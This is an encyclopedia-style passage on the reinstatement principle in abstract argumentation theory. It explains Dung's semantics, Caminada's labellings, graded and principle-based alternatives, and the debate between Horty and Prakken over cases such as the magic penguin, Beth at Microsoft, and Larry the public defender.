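# The reinstatement principle: whether an argument recovers fully when its attackers are defeated

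## What the reinstatement principle says

Reinstatement is a rule in the formal theory of argumentation, the part of logic and artificial intelligence that studies what to conclude from conflicting arguments. Under the rule, a reasoner accepts an argument when other accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. An argument that lost its standing to an objection therefore regains it once someone refutes the objection. Most formal systems for defeasible reasoning (reasoning whose conclusions new information can overturn) include the rule in some form. Its defenders think a refuted objection no longer gives a reason for doubt. Some critics think the argument remains somewhat weakened, and a few think it ends up stronger than it was before the objection.

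The standard version comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to give a scientific account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." An example from Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, has the pattern in its smallest form:

- A: Tweety flies, because Tweety is a bird.
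- B: Tweety does not fly, because an observer saw that Tweety is a penguin.
- C: The sighting is unreliable, because the observer made it during a blizzard.

Suppose A is an argument that Tweety flies, B attacks A, C attacks B, and nothing attacks C. Someone who has heard only A should believe that Tweety flies, but should stop believing it after hearing B. Under the reinstatement principle, they should believe it again after hearing C, even though C gives no new reason to think that Tweety flies.

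### Frameworks and extensions

Dung's theory leaves out the content of arguments. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs (X, Y), each meaning that X attacks Y. For the chain, AR = {A, B, C} and attacks = {(B, A), (C, B)}. A's status depends only on its place in this graph.

A set of arguments is conflict-free when no member attacks any member of the set. Five of the chain's eight subsets are conflict-free: the empty set ∅, {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, C}.

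A set S defends an argument X when, for each attacker of X, some member of S attacks that attacker. (Dung calls X "acceptable with respect to" S.) So {C} defends A, because C attacks B, A's only attacker. Every set, including the empty set, defends C because C has no attackers. The characteristic function F maps each set S to F(S), the set of all arguments that S defends.

A conflict-free set is admissible if it defends all its members. An admissible set is a complete extension if it also contains everything it defends. Equivalently, a conflict-free set S is a complete extension exactly when S = F(S).

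| Conflict-free set S | F(S) | Admissible? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | {C} | yes | no, it leaves out C |
| {A} | {C} | no, it has no answer to B | no |
| {B} | {C} | no, it has no answer to C | no |
| {C} | {A, C} | yes | no, it leaves out A |
| {A, C} | {A, C} | yes | yes |

The last two rows differ in whether they require reinstatement. A reasoner who accepts C and withholds judgement on A holds a consistent position and can defend all of it. That position is admissible but not complete, because it defends A without accepting it. Dung describes the complete extensions as the positions of a confident agent who believes everything he can defend, so in the chain such an agent must accept A.

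The other three kinds of extension are special cases of the complete ones:

- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. For a finite framework one can build it by starting from nothing and applying F until the result stops changing: F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C}, F({A, C}) = {A, C}.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. On the chain that is again {A, C}.
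- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. The only argument outside {A, C} is B, and C attacks B, so {A, C} qualifies.

Dung proved that a framework has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable, whenever it contains no infinite sequence of arguments each attacked by the next. A cycle of attacks produces such a sequence because it can be followed forever. The chain has no cycle, so a reasoner accepts A under any of Dung's four acceptance semantics (rules for deciding which arguments in a framework to accept).

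Some later semantics give up the rule. The naive semantics accepts any conflict-free set that cannot grow without conflict, so on the chain it allows {B} as well as {A, C}, even though C attacks B and nothing attacks C. Other departures appear only in cycles. *SCC-recursiveness in infinite argumentation (extended version)* (2025) uses three arguments in a ring, where a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a. Several semantics, including CF2, accept {a} here. That set defends c but cannot include it, because c attacks a. CF2 extensions always contain the grounded extension, so CF2 still reinstates A on the chain.

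### Labels instead of sets

In 2006 Caminada, in *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, restated the theory in a form that makes the rule easier to see. Each argument gets one of three labels: "in" (accepted), "out" (rejected) or "undecided". Two conditions govern the labels:

- an argument is in if and only if all its attackers are out;
- an argument is out if and only if at least one of its attackers is in.

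C has no attackers, so the condition that all its attackers are out holds trivially, and C is in. B is out because its attacker C is in. A is in because its only attacker, B, is out. No other labelling works. If A were out, B would have to be in, which would require C to be out, but C can't be out because it has no attackers.

Caminada proved that the labellings that meet the two conditions correspond one to one with Dung's complete extensions. Each extension consists of the arguments its labelling marks "in". A labelling gives a preferred extension if no other such labelling marks all the same arguments "in" and adds more. The labelling with the fewest "in" arguments gives the grounded extension, and the labellings that leave no argument undecided give the stable extensions.

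The third label, undecided, is for conflicts that nothing resolves. Suppose that B and C attack each other. Three labellings then meet the conditions: the old one, one with B in and both A and C out, and one that leaves all three arguments undecided. The grounded extension is therefore empty. To reinstate A, C must defeat B, not just attack it.

### Rebutting and undercutting

A framework records that B attacks A, but not how. In *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, Modgil and Prakken (2018) distinguish three parts of an argument that can be attacked: its premises, its conclusion, and the step from the premises to the conclusion.

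A rebutting attack gives a reason for the opposite conclusion. B rebuts A, since one concludes that Tweety does not fly and the other that Tweety does. An undercutting attack leaves the conclusion alone and denies that the premises support it in this case. The classic example comes from the philosopher John Pollock. An object looks red, so one infers that it is red; then one learns that a red light is shining on it. The light is no evidence that the object has some other colour, but it takes away the reason for thinking it red. C works in the same way. A blizzard does not show that Tweety is something other than a penguin, only that a sighting in such weather is poor evidence. An attack on a premise, for instance an argument that Tweety is not a bird at all, goes by the name of undermining. (Usage varies, and some writers call this last kind undercutting.)

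Rebuttal is mutual, because if B contradicts A, then A contradicts B. Drawing a single arrow from B to A therefore requires a reason to prefer B. Here, the reason is that information about penguins is more specific than information about birds in general. Modgil and Prakken let a rebuttal succeed only if its target is not the stronger argument. They exempt undercutters from this test because an undercutter is already a reason not to draw the inference. The arrows in the chain represent attacks that have passed any test that applies.

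A's final status does not depend on the direction of the first attack. If A attacked B in return, C would still be in, B out and A in. Dung's opening example has this structure. Two people from countries at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for refusing to recognise his own, and the second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then answers that the second's government is a terrorist government. The first and second arguments attack each other and the third attacks the second, so the first speaker wins.

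### Simple and floating reinstatement

The chain is a case of simple reinstatement, in which one definite argument defeats the attacker. In floating reinstatement the attacker falls to one of two rivals, and nobody can tell which. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, illustrate it with an animal named Cody:

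- A: Cody does not fly, so Cody cannot escape by flying.
- B: Cody is a bird, so Cody flies.
- C: Cody is a rabbit, so Cody is not a bird.
- D: Cody is a cat, so Cody is not a bird.

B attacks A. C and D each attack B, and they also attack each other because Cody cannot be both a rabbit and a cat. Every argument now has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅. The grounded extension is therefore empty, and no argument is accepted, including A. The preferred extensions are {A, C} and {A, D}, and both are stable. A belongs to both, so a reasoner who accepts the arguments found in every preferred extension will accept A without deciding whether Cody is a rabbit or a cat.

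Writers disagree about which answer is right. Caminada points out that leaving every argument undecided is also a coherent labelling of such a graph, and thinks that accepting fewer arguments is a weak reason to ignore it. Prakken (2025), in the course reader *Computational Argumentation*, prefers to distinguish different senses in which an argument can be justified. In the simple case the helper is itself justified, while in the floating case each helper is only defensible. The disagreement is mostly about whether B has been defeated, so a person can fully accept the reinstatement rule and still refuse to accept A in Cody's case. The simple chain is a cleaner test of the rule because nobody doubts that C defeats B there.

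### Accepted again, or as good as new

Dung's theory has no degrees of strength. People often say that his rule restores an argument to full strength, but this can only mean that the argument receives the same status as an unattacked one. *An Extension-Based Argument-Ranking Semantics* (2024) explains that extensions sort arguments into just three classes: those in every extension, those in only some, and those in none. In the chain, A and C are both in the top class. A is also in the top class when it is the only argument in the framework.

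Suppose B attacks A, and C defeats B. Saying that A recovers fully combines two claims. The first, restored acceptance, is that a reasoner should accept A again. The second, restored strength, is that A is then as good as if nobody had ever raised B. Dung's definitions imply restored acceptance but not restored strength. Two accepted arguments may differ in strength, just as two students who pass an exam may have earned different marks. Someone who believes in restored strength must also claim that A and C have no degrees of strength beyond acceptance, so nothing separates them once both are accepted.

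A and C differ even in Dung's construction, though the final result does not record the difference. C enters the grounded extension at the first application of F because it has no attackers. A enters only at the second because it depends on C to defeat B. This could mean that A is weaker, or that A is exactly as strong as C for now but could be defeated in more ways later, since a successful attack on C would reinstate B. The definitions do not decide between these readings.

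Most critics of full restoration dispute that a defended argument regains its full strength. In *Ranking-based Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks* (2013), Amgoud and Ben-Naim consider the same three-argument chain and object that Dung's semantics puts all accepted arguments on one level, a feature they call flatness. They rank the unattacked argument above the defended one and conclude that there is "no full reinstatement". Their general principle, void precedence, places an unattacked argument strictly above any attacked argument, however well defended. They still give defence some weight, since of two arguments with equally many attackers, they rank one with a defender above one with none. A ranking alone does not determine which arguments to accept, but Amgoud and Ben-Naim offer theirs as a refinement of the grounded verdict on the chain and do not dispute that verdict. In *Graduality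 in Argumentation* (2011), Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex replace the yes-or-no classification with graded values and likewise let a defender raise both an argument's value and its chance of selection.

Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen note in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments* that not everyone who wants degrees of acceptability wants void precedence. According to *A parametrized ranking-based semantics compatible with persuasion principles*, void precedence is incompatible with a faithful model of procatalepsis, in which a speaker raises and answers an objection before the audience can raise it. If procatalepsis works, an argument with a refuted attacker may do better than one with no attacker.

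Restored acceptance has fewer opponents. The best known is the philosopher John Horty, who rejects it for chains in which all three arguments conflict in their final conclusions. In one such chain, C is "Tweety flies because it is a magic penguin" instead of the blizzard argument. Horty accepts that Tweety flies, but denies that the original argument from being a bird is acceptable again, since the magic now explains the flying. His objection does not cover the blizzard version, in which C attacks only an intermediate step toward B's conclusion.

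## The case for full restoration

Defenders of full restoration think that an objection matters only while it is undefeated. Under Dung's definitions, an argument is accepted again once all its attackers are defeated, but the definitions don't establish that it regains its full strength, so that claim needs separate support.

### The last word

Dung's exchange between two people from warring countries depends on the common-sense rule that whoever causes a state of affairs is responsible for it, unless they had a justification. The first speaker uses the rule to blame the second's government for the lack of negotiations, and the second uses it to blame the first's government. Dung notes that neither can then claim victory without hurting his own position. The first speaker resolves this by accusing the second's government of terrorism. If the charge is true, the first speaker's government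 had a good reason to refuse recognition, and the second speaker can no longer use the rule to blame it.

The first speaker's two arguments are i₁ and i₂, and the reply is a. Without i₂, i₁ and a attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty and there are two preferred extensions, {i₁} and {a}. With i₂ added, F(∅) = {i₂} and F({i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}, so a reasoner should accept i₁. The charge of terrorism, i₂, only defeats the reply and gives no new reason to think that the second government is blocking the talks.

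For Dung, the first speaker wins, provided the exchange stops there. The second speaker could deny the charge, and if the denial held up, the dispute would reopen. So having the last word must mean that no available argument counters the final one, not that the other side ran out of time.

Dung concedes that nobody can prove formally that his theory is correct, and offers two large examples instead. The first is that several existing systems of defeasible reasoning, including Reiter's default logic and Pollock's system, are special cases of his theory. The second is the "stable solution" of a game, which von Neumann and Morgenstern defined as a set of outcomes in which no member dominates another and every outcome outside the set is dominated by some member. Stable extensions have the same definition, with "attacks" in place of "dominates". A dominated outcome can therefore belong to the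 solution, provided that a member of the solution dominates the outcome that dominates it. This is decent evidence that reinstatement is more than a quirk of one formalism. But an outcome is either in a solution or outside it, so the parallel can't show that a recovered argument is as strong as it was before.

### The argument in steps

The main argument for full restoration does address strength. Suppose accepted arguments defeat all of A's attackers.

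1. An attacker counts against its target only while it stands.
2. A defeated attacker does not stand.
3. Only an argument's attackers count against it.
4. Therefore, nothing counts against A.
5. If nothing counts against A, then A has the same standing as it would have if nobody had attacked it.
6. Therefore, A recovers fully.

In *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion*, Caminada combines the first two premises when he describes an accepted argument's attackers as "rejected and hence neutralized".

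The blizzard example shows why the premises are attractive. Suppose Ann hears that Tweety is a bird, then hears about the penguin sighting, and then learns that the observer was looking through a blizzard. Ben hears only that Tweety is a bird. If the blizzard makes the sighting worthless, then Ann and Ben have equally good evidence that Tweety flies. It would be odd for Ann to be less confident than Ben because of a report she considers worthless.

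The example works so well because C undercuts B. Full restoration is harder to defend when C rebuts B. If C merely outweighs B, B may still be a reason for the opposite conclusion, and it is less obvious that B has stopped counting.

Critics reject different premises:

- Someone who thinks that an objection leaves a mark even after a complete refutation denies premise 1. Amgoud and Ben-Naim's void precedence fits this view, since it ranks A below any unattacked argument whatever happens to A's attackers.
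- Someone who thinks that refutation usually removes most of an objection's force, but not all of it, denies premise 2. On this view Ann should be slightly less confident than Ben because the observer might have seen well enough despite the snow.
- Horty can also be read as denying premise 1. In his magic-penguin case, the penguin argument loses, but it still stops "Tweety is a bird" from being a good reason to think that Tweety flies.
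- Someone who thinks that surviving an objection makes an argument stronger denies premise 5. They can agree that nothing counts against A, and add that its survival now counts in its favour.

One could also deny premise 5 because A now depends on C and would fall again if someone refuted C. A defender can answer that this describes what might happen to A later. Ben's belief is also open to future objections, including the same penguin sighting, which he has not yet heard about.

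### Defeaters of defeaters

Epistemologists reached a similar principle while studying justified belief. They use the term "defeater" for a consideration that removes a belief's justification. A second consideration can restore the justification by defeating the defeater.

Pollock gave the idea a precise form in *Defeasible Reasoning* (1987). At level 0, every argument is in. At each later level, an argument is in if and only if no argument that was in at the level before defeats it. An argument is ultimately undefeated if, from some level on, it is always in. For the blizzard chain, the levels run as follows:

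| Level | A: Tweety flies | B: it is a penguin | C: there was a blizzard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | in | in |
| 1 | out | out | in |
| 2 | in | out | in |
| 3 and later | in | out | in |

A is out at level 1 because B is still in at level 0. By level 2, B is out, and A is in from then on. Dung showed that Pollock's system is a form of grounded argumentation, which explains why the two theories agree here.

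Lehrer and Paxson's *Knowledge: Undefeated Justified True Belief* (1969) describes a well-known case in which a man sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to him, Tom's mother has said that Tom was far away that day and that his identical twin, John, was in the library. But she is a pathological liar, and John does not exist. Lehrer and Paxson judge that the man knows Tom stole the book. If he had heard only about the mother's statement, he would have lost his justification, and learning that she lies would have restored it. Their definition of knowledge gives the right answer by limiting which facts can act as defeaters, but the case also illustrates how one defeater can cancel another.

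These examples support premises 1 and 2 fairly well. They don't settle whether premise 5 is true, because a person can know something, or be justified in believing it, with more or less confidence.

### Answering every objection

The maxim about the last word suggests that an argument is acceptable if someone who puts it forward can answer every objection. Caminada (2017), in *Argumentation semantics as formal discussion*, makes this idea precise by matching each of several mainstream semantics with a type of discussion. An argument is justified under one of these semantics if and only if it is possible to win a discussion of the matching type.

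For preferred semantics, the discussion is Socratic. The proponent claims that an argument is in, and the opponent tries to lead him into a contradiction by drawing out what the claim commits him to. In the blizzard chain, the opponent points out that if A is in, B must be out, and asks why B is out. The proponent answers that C is in. Nothing attacks C, so the opponent has no more questions and the proponent wins.

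The same test can expose a bad position. Suppose three witnesses testify only about each other: a says that b is unreliable, b says that c is, and c says that a is. If the proponent claims that a is in, then c must be out. For c to be out, its only attacker, b, must be in. But a attacks b, so a must then be out, which contradicts the proponent's claim.

Socratic discussion is a lenient test. If Cody is either a rabbit or a cat, the proponent may choose "rabbit" and defend that choice consistently. The proponent would lose the stricter discussion that grounded semantics requires in this case, but wins both kinds of discussion on the blizzard chain.

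Treating argument as a discussion with rules fits full restoration, because a proponent who answers an objection wins just as fully as one who faced none. However, a judge could award marks as well as a win, and the rules don't specify how many marks to deduct when a proponent has had to answer an objection.

### Why abstaining is not enough

A cautious reasoner might accept C, reject B and take no view on A. The earlier table of admissible sets showed that this position is consistent and can defend itself. Supporters of the rule need to explain what is wrong with this position.

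Caminada asked what minimal conditions any treatment of reinstatement should meet. His labelling rules allow exactly the complete extensions, and he argues that each of these is a reasonable position because its holder can answer questions about it from the position itself. But the rules already require reinstatement, because an argument must be labelled "in" whenever all its attackers are labelled "out". So the match with complete extensions can't be independent support for reinstatement.

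Comparing two kinds of labelling gives a better argument. In an admissible labelling, a reasoner must be able to explain each acceptance or rejection by the labels of the argument's attackers. In a complete labelling, he must also be able to explain why he leaves an argument undecided. *The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (van der Torre and Vesic, 2017) gives the condition that an undecided argument must have no accepted attacker and at least one attacker that the reasoner has not rejected. The cautious reasoner can't meet this condition for A, because he has rejected B, its only attacker. He accepted C because it had no undefeated attacker, and by his own account A has none either.

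Someone who thinks people may always suspend judgement will not find this decisive, but they would then have to allow suspending judgement even about C, which nobody has ever objected to.

Accepting A is also safe. Dung's Fundamental Lemma states that if an admissible set S defends A, then S with A added is still admissible. The proof rules out any conflict between A and S. If a member of S attacked A, some member of S would attack that attacker, because S defends A. This is impossible because S has no internal conflicts. If A attacked a member of S, some member of S would attack A, because S defends its members, and the previous step ruled that out. The larger set still defends everything that S defended, so the cautious reasoner would give up nothing by accepting A.

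*Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Skiba, Rienstra and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to rankings of whole sets of arguments. Its principle has a mild form, in which adding a defended argument without creating a conflict never makes a set less plausible, and a demanding form, in which it always makes the set more plausible. Under the demanding form, {A, C} ranks above {C} on the chain. So a person can rank positions by plausibility and still think that the reasoner who abstains on A has made a mistake.

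### Three versions of the criterion

Baroni and Giacomin (2007), in *On principle-based evaluation of extension-based argumentation semantics*, thought that there were by then too many semantics to judge them example by example. They proposed general criteria instead, and reinstatement is one of them. It comes in three versions:

- Full reinstatement: an extension contains every argument it defends.
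- Weak reinstatement: an extension contains every argument it strongly defends. Strong defence may not run in a circle, so it has to begin with arguments that have no attackers.
- Conflict-free reinstatement: an extension contains every argument it defends, unless adding the argument would create a conflict.

Weak reinstatement still applies to the blizzard chain, because C has no attackers, but not to the Cody example, where "rabbit" is defended against "cat" only by its own counterattack.

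Van der Torre and Vesic compare fifteen semantics, and eight of them satisfy all three versions. Uri Andrews and Luca San Mauro added four more in *SCC-recursiveness in infinite argumentation (extended version)*. The combined results are:

| Semantics | Full | Weak | Conflict-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, grounded, preferred, stable, semi-stable, ideal, eager, prudent stable | yes | yes | yes |
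| CF2, stage2 and their 2025 transfinite versions | no | yes | yes |
| Naive, stage, and the 2025 semantics CF1.5 and stage1.5 | no | no | yes |
| Prudent grounded, prudent complete, prudent preferred | no | no | no |

The ring of three witnesses explains most of the failures of full reinstatement. Its conflict-free sets are ∅, {a}, {b} and {c}, so naive semantics accepts each witness on its own. Stage semantics selects the conflict-free sets that, together with everything they attack, cover as many arguments as possible. {a} covers a and b, {b} covers b and c, and {c} covers c and a, so all three qualify. CF2 treats the ring as a single block and applies naive semantics inside it. All three semantics therefore allow {a}, even though it defends c and cannot include it.

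One reason to give up reinstatement is to treat even and odd rings of attacks alike. Under preferred semantics, two witnesses who accuse each other give a choice between {a} and {b}, while three witnesses who each accuse the next in a ring give only the empty set. Baroni and Giacomin considered this difference a problem, and CF2 removes it. *A Plausibility Semantics for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) proposes another semantics that violates reinstatement because of the way it handles rings of three.

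The ring is a weak objection to the rule. The set {a} cannot defend itself against c, so it was never admissible and the Fundamental Lemma never applied to it. The problem comes from accepting an argument that one cannot defend. A person could adopt CF2 for rings and still hold that A recovers fully once the blizzard defeats the penguin sighting.

### What giving up the rule costs

Semantics that fail even weak reinstatement have stranger results. Suppose we add to the ring a piece of film, x, which shows that witness c lied and which nothing attacks. Then a should be accepted, because c was its only attacker, and b should be rejected, because a attacks it. CF2 gives this result. It removes c, which leaves a simple chain, and evaluates a before b. CF1.5 also removes c but does not divide what remains any further. It accepts any maximal conflict-free set from a and b, so it allows {x, b} as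 well as {x, a}. A reasoner may therefore accept b and reject a, even though a's only attacker has been defeated.

Andrews and San Mauro had a reason to accept the loss of weak reinstatement in CF1.5. In infinite frameworks, CF2's repeated division into smaller blocks may never end, which leaves the semantics undefined. Their transfinite version of CF2 continues the division through infinitely many stages and keeps weak reinstatement, but it is not known whether it always yields an extension when each argument has finitely many attackers. CF1.5, which divides only once, always yields at least one under that condition.

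The prudent semantics depart from the rule in a way that bears more directly on premise 1. They forbid accepting two arguments together if one indirectly attacks the other, meaning that a path with an odd number of attacks leads from one to the other. The blizzard chain passes this test because the path from C to A has two attacks. But suppose someone also objects that the observer is short-sighted (D), and someone answers that she was wearing her glasses (E). Then E attacks D, D attacks B and B attacks A, so a path of three attacks leads from E to A.

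C and E have no attackers, and C still defeats the sighting. Dung's semantics accept A, C and E together: there was a blizzard, the observer wore her glasses, and Tweety flies. The prudent grounded extension is only {C, E}. The prudent preferred extensions are {C, E} and {A, C}, so a reasoner may believe that the observer wore glasses or that Tweety flies, but not both. The only connection between these two claims is a sighting that the blizzard has already discredited. Anyone who finds it absurd to have to choose between them has some reason to agree that a defeated attacker should no longer affect which arguments are accepted.

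A more general problem arises once arguments have contents. Caminada and Giacomin (2014), in *Introducing the Special Issue on 20 Years of Argument-Based Inference*, report that several systems that build arguments from rules meet basic standards of rationality under any semantics based on complete extensions. These standards include consistency and closure, which means accepting whatever strictly follows from what one already accepts. CF2 does not guarantee that they are met. This matters because people also argue about what to do, and inconsistent conclusions can recommend actions that nobody could perform together. Caminada and Giacomin still consider CF2 useful as a source of extra information when a framework contains odd rings.

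Closure depends on reinstatement in particular. Suppose a reasoner accepts an argument that Ann is in Paris, and extends it with the strict step that anyone in Paris is in France. If nobody can attack a strict step, every attack on the longer argument is also an attack on the shorter one. Whatever defends the shorter argument therefore defends the longer one, and reinstatement requires the reasoner to accept the longer one too. Without reinstatement, he could accept that Ann is in Paris and abstain on whether she is in France. This is a strong reason to accept defended arguments, but not to restore their full strength. A reasoner could still accept both conclusions if he remained slightly less sure that Ann is in Paris after an objection was refuted.

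## The objection that some arguments should stay defeated

In *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning*, Horty (2001) rejects only what Prakken calls direct reinstatement, in which B's final conclusion contradicts A's and C's contradicts B's. He accepts indirect reinstatement, in which C attacks an intermediate step in B, as the blizzard argument does.

### Chickens with jet packs

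The objection grew out of work on inheritance networks, which store general knowledge as a diagram of classes and properties. A link from "elephant" to "grey" means that elephants are typically grey. Members of a class inherit its properties unless more specific information contradicts this. *A Clash of Intuitions* (Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, 1987) gives the example of Clyde, a royal elephant. Elephants are grey and royal elephants are not, so Clyde is not grey. Claims about the narrower class take precedence because they can allow for exceptions.

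Four years later Touretzky, Thomason and Horty, in *A Skeptic's Menagerie*, considered a narrower class that has its own exceptions. Birds fly, chickens do not, and chickens with jet packs do. If the jet pack defeats the argument that a chicken doesn't fly, a network with reinstatement also restores the argument that it flies because it is a bird. But being a bird is not why a chicken with a jet pack flies. The three researchers concluded that networks should not restore such arguments. Otherwise any defeated argument is accepted if its conclusion happens to hold, even when more specific information has undercut its reasons.

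They also considered a case that seems to favour reinstatement. Wild chickens can fly because their wings are stronger than those of domestic chickens. Being a bird explains why they can fly, so the argument from being a bird ought to count. Touretzky and colleagues answered that the diagram was incomplete. If one adds that birds have strong wings, that chickens have weak ones, and that wild chickens are an exception to this weakness, the argument from being a bird goes through by way of the strong wings. Nothing defeats that argument, so it does not need reinstating. Horty's side had already explained away an awkward example by redrawing it, and Prakken later used the same move against Horty.

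With reinstatement, one can define the accepted conclusions by a single fixed-point equation, much like Dung's S = F(S). The only definitions then known without reinstatement had to build up the conclusions in stages. The three researchers conceded that this might be a theoretical reason to prefer reinstatement.

### The magic penguin and the Microsoft millionaire

Horty's 2001 article criticizes two logical systems for defeasible argument, Prakken and Sartor's and Kowalski and Toni's, both developed with legal reasoning in mind. In Prakken's account, Horty's objection begins with the example of a magic penguin. The narrower class takes priority each time, so the argument from being a bird (A) loses to the argument from being a penguin (B), which loses to the argument from being a magic penguin (C). The grounded extension of this chain is {A, C}, but Horty would accept only C.

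One could shrug this off. Tweety does fly, so accepting A as well leads to no false belief about that. Horty considers this response and rejects it with an example in which reinstatement also gets the conclusion wrong. Beth has just joined department X at Microsoft:

- A: Most people who work for Microsoft are millionaires, so Beth is a millionaire.
- B: Most newcomers to the company have less than half a million, so Beth does too.
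- C: Most newcomers to department X have half a million or more, so Beth does too.

The attacks again form a chain. C defeats B and nothing else attacks A, so under Dung's theory the reasoner should accept that Beth is a millionaire. But the evidence supports only "at least half a million". Suppose every newcomer to department X has exactly $600,000, so that none of them is a millionaire. All three generalisations can still be true, provided the department is small and most long-serving employees are millionaires.

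Beth's case is a stronger objection than the chicken or the penguin. We already know from the jet pack that the chicken flies, so restoring the argument that it flies because it is a bird only adds a bad reason for a true belief. In Beth's case, A's conclusion goes beyond C's, and the extra half million comes from a generalisation about a workforce she does not resemble.

### Larry the public defender

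Horty also objected to the way Dung-style systems first collect all the arguments and only then decide which to accept. The example is Larry, a public defender who rents a home in Brentwood, a wealthy part of Los Angeles:

- A: Larry is rich, because public defenders are lawyers and lawyers are rich.
- B: Larry is not rich, because public defenders are not rich.
- C: Larry is rich, because people who live in Brentwood are rich.
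- D: Larry is not rich, because people who rent in Brentwood are not rich.

B defeats A and D defeats C because the argument based on the narrower class wins in each pair. Neither Larry's job nor his address takes priority over the other, so A and D attack each other, as do B and C. A more specific argument defeats each argument that Larry is rich, so one would expect the conclusion that he is not rich, but Dung's semantics do not give that conclusion. Every argument has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {B, D} and {A, C}. The set {A, C} is a preferred extension because its members defend each other. C attacks B, which had defeated A, and A attacks D, which had defeated C.

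Horty would instead build arguments step by step and evaluate them along the way. In a passage that Prakken quotes, indefensible arguments "are discarded at once, and so cannot influence the status of others." This procedure discards A as soon as B defeats it and C as soon as D defeats it, which leaves B and D with no opponents.

Prakken doubts that the order in which arguments are built matters here. Someone who evaluates arguments while building them must still decide whether A is indefensible once B has appeared. If another argument might defeat B, the answer depends on whether B's defeat could help A, which is the original question about reinstatement. He therefore treats Larry's case as another objection to reinstatement.

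### Writing the exceptions into the rules

Prakken agrees with Horty that the general rule should not apply to the magic penguin or to Beth, and that reinstatement gives the wrong result when one represents these cases with simple rules of the form "Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires". He accepts this as a criticism of his earlier work with Sartor, but he attributes the error to the simple rules and keeps reinstatement.

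His remedy is to give each rule an exception clause. For Beth, the rules become:

- A Microsoft employee has at least a million, unless exceptional as a Microsoft employee.
- A new employee has less than half a million, unless exceptional as a new employee.
- A new employee in department X has at least half a million, unless exceptional in that group.
- Every new employee is exceptional as a Microsoft employee.
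- Every new employee in department X is exceptional as a new employee.

The last two rules produce arguments D and E. D concludes that Beth is exceptional as a Microsoft employee, because she is new. E concludes that she is exceptional as a new employee, because she is in department X. D undercuts A and E undercuts B. Nothing attacks C, D or E, so F(∅) = {C, D, E}, and applying F again adds nothing. A stays out because D still attacks it. E does not attack D, because Beth is still a new employee even if she is an exceptional one.

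On this representation the reinstatement rule still holds, but it does not apply to A, because one of A's attackers is undefeated.

The same treatment works for Larry. Public defenders are exceptional lawyers, which undercuts A, and Brentwood tenants are exceptional residents, which undercuts C. With A and C defeated, a reasoner can accept B and D and conclude that Larry is not rich. Reinstatement even helps produce Horty's preferred answer, because C attacks B, and the argument that tenants are exceptional reinstates B by defeating C. Horty can accept this step because that argument attacks C's inference and not its conclusion.

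### Theft, testimony and statistics

It might seem simpler to drop direct reinstatement than to write out so many exceptions. Prakken's reason for keeping it is that some direct cases seem to come out right. Suppose a poor man steals during a riot, and that three rules bear on his sentence:

- A: For theft, up to six years in prison is acceptable.
- B: For theft out of poverty, more than three years is not acceptable.
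- C: For theft during a riot, only more than four years is acceptable.

Argument C takes priority over argument B, and B over argument A. Prakken thinks the sentence should be between four and six years. The four-year minimum comes from C, but the six-year maximum can only come from A, so A must have recovered after C defeated B.

His other example has three witnesses. John says that the suspect stabbed the victim. Bob, who is more credible than John, says that the suspect did not kill the victim. Al, who is more credible still and perhaps always right, says that the suspect did kill the victim. Prakken finds it quite reasonable to believe John, because the only witness against him was wrong. Yet the structure is the same as in Beth's case. Al's testimony establishes that the suspect killed the victim, and John's adds that it was by stabbing, which Al never mentioned.

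Prakken explains the difference by the kind of knowledge involved. Statistical reasoning has to use the total evidence, so a figure for a narrow group rules out using the figure for the wider group. Once we know that Beth is a new employee, the average for all Microsoft employees is no longer a reason to think that she is rich. He suggests that reasons for punishment, by contrast, only outweigh one another. Poverty is a reason for a shorter sentence, but it does not show that the ordinary range for theft was the wrong place to start.

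The witness case is the more convincing of the two. Bob's denial is a reason to think that John is wrong, but not that he is a bad observer. The theft case depends on a view about sentencing that a lawyer could dispute. Its parallel with Beth is also looser than Prakken suggests, because "at least half a million" follows from "millionaire", but a minimum of four years does not follow from a maximum of six.

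Prakken also objects to Horty's practice of discarding arguments at once. In the example, Dixon is a Quaker and a Republican who lives in Chicago. Quakers tend to be pacifists and Republicans tend not to be, and neither tendency is stronger. Pacifists tend not to own guns. People in Chicago tend to own them, but this tendency is weaker than the one about pacifists. Horty's method discards both arguments about pacifism as soon as they conflict, so it never builds the argument that Dixon has no gun, leaving the conclusion that he has one. A more cautious reasoner would say that Dixon may be a pacifist and leave the question of the gun open. The grounded extension also leaves it open, because it is empty.

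Makinson and Schlechta named arguments of this kind "zombies", since they are too weak for anyone to accept but can still stop others. Touretzky and colleagues had already noticed the problem in 1987, in a similar example about Nixon, and granted that carrying the uncertainty forward might be preferable. The problem is a serious fault in Horty's method, but it gives little support to direct reinstatement. Prakken's own exception clauses keep A out in Beth's case without discarding any argument early, so one can agree with Horty about Beth and still suspend judgement about Dixon's gun.

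### Maximal specificity

Bodanza and Alessio (2014), in *Reinstatement and the Requirement of Maximal Specificity in Argument Systems*, also want to keep reinstatement, but without relying on someone to represent each case correctly. They argue that general principles of representation might be hard to find, whereas one could define conditions under which arguments defeat each other. Every counterexample they found in the literature involves arguments that can be compared by specificity.

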